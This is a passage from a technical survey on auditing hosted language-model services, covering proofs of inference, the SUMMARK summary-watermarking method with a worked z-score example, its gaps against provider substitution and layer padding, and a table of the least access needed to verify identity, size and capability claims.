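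Newer work is meant to cover what commercial services run. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden instructions and rule for choosing tokens. The proof covers hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer, and allows a small, publicly stated share of numerical deviations. A provider that secretly shortened the context or switched to lower precision would break its commitment. But the proof must hide the number of layers, the width and whether the model is a mixture of experts, so a customer could verify that the committed model had answered without learning anything about its size.

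*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a valid proof of correct inference does not establish how much computation was used. An auditor who needs that figure has to get it from the hardware.

### Audits in which the provider takes part

A provider can also cooperate only once, before the service starts, and give no access to its servers afterwards. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes a method of this kind called SUMMARK, which uses the short summaries of hidden reasoning that some services show with their answers.

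A trusted auditor first enrols each model and uses a secret key to choose a set of vocabulary tokens for it. The auditor then trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that makes the model use those tokens slightly more often in its summaries. The provider switches the adapter on only for summaries, so it doesn't affect the answers. To check a summary, the auditor counts the tokens from the claimed model's set and calculates

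*Z* = (count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation

where the expected count and standard deviation come from earlier summaries of the same length by that model. Suppose genuine summaries of 100 tokens contain 60 from the set on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with only 35 then has a score of −5, which is strong evidence that another model wrote it. The auditor can also calculate the score for every enrolled model and pick the highest.

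The method reliably detected swaps between model families and between sizes within a family, with few false alarms. It treats a quantised version as the same model. It is meant to withstand deleting or reordering sentences, but a complete rewrite by another language model can weaken the signal.

SUMMARK certifies the summary but not the answer, so a provider that generates them separately could use the enrolled model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. Preventing this would require attestation or some other link between the two. SUMMARK also requires that the provider can use the adapter but cannot extract the secret key or the token sets, for example because the auditor hosts that part of the service.

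At enrolment, an auditor who received the padded Llama's weights could count 15.0 billion parameters, bypass the 32 added layers and record that the remaining 8.0 billion are enough. SUMMARK's definition of identity includes the parameter count, but its later checks test only whether a summary fits the enrolled model. If the adapter changes only the original layers, those checks would not reveal that the server started skipping the padding after enrolment.

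### The least access for each claim

The table below has three rows for the size claim because the server may not use every parameter in the file, and some of the parameters it uses may have no effect.

| Claim | Least access that can support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the service answers like the claimed model | Answers, plus a reference model or the developer's own service | Padding and very small changes |
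| Identity: the server uses exactly the claimed weights | A commitment linked to the claimed model, plus attestation or a full proof of inference | Useful size |
| Size: the model file has *N* parameters | The weights | Whether the server uses the file |
| Size: the server computes with *N* parameters per token | Attestation of reviewed software and known weights, or counters protected from tampering | Whether those parameters affect the answer |
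| Size: the answers require *N* parameters | None in practice; the weights give only an upper limit | How much smaller an equivalent model could be |
| Capability: the service can do *Y* | Answers to new test problems | Other tasks, settings and dates |
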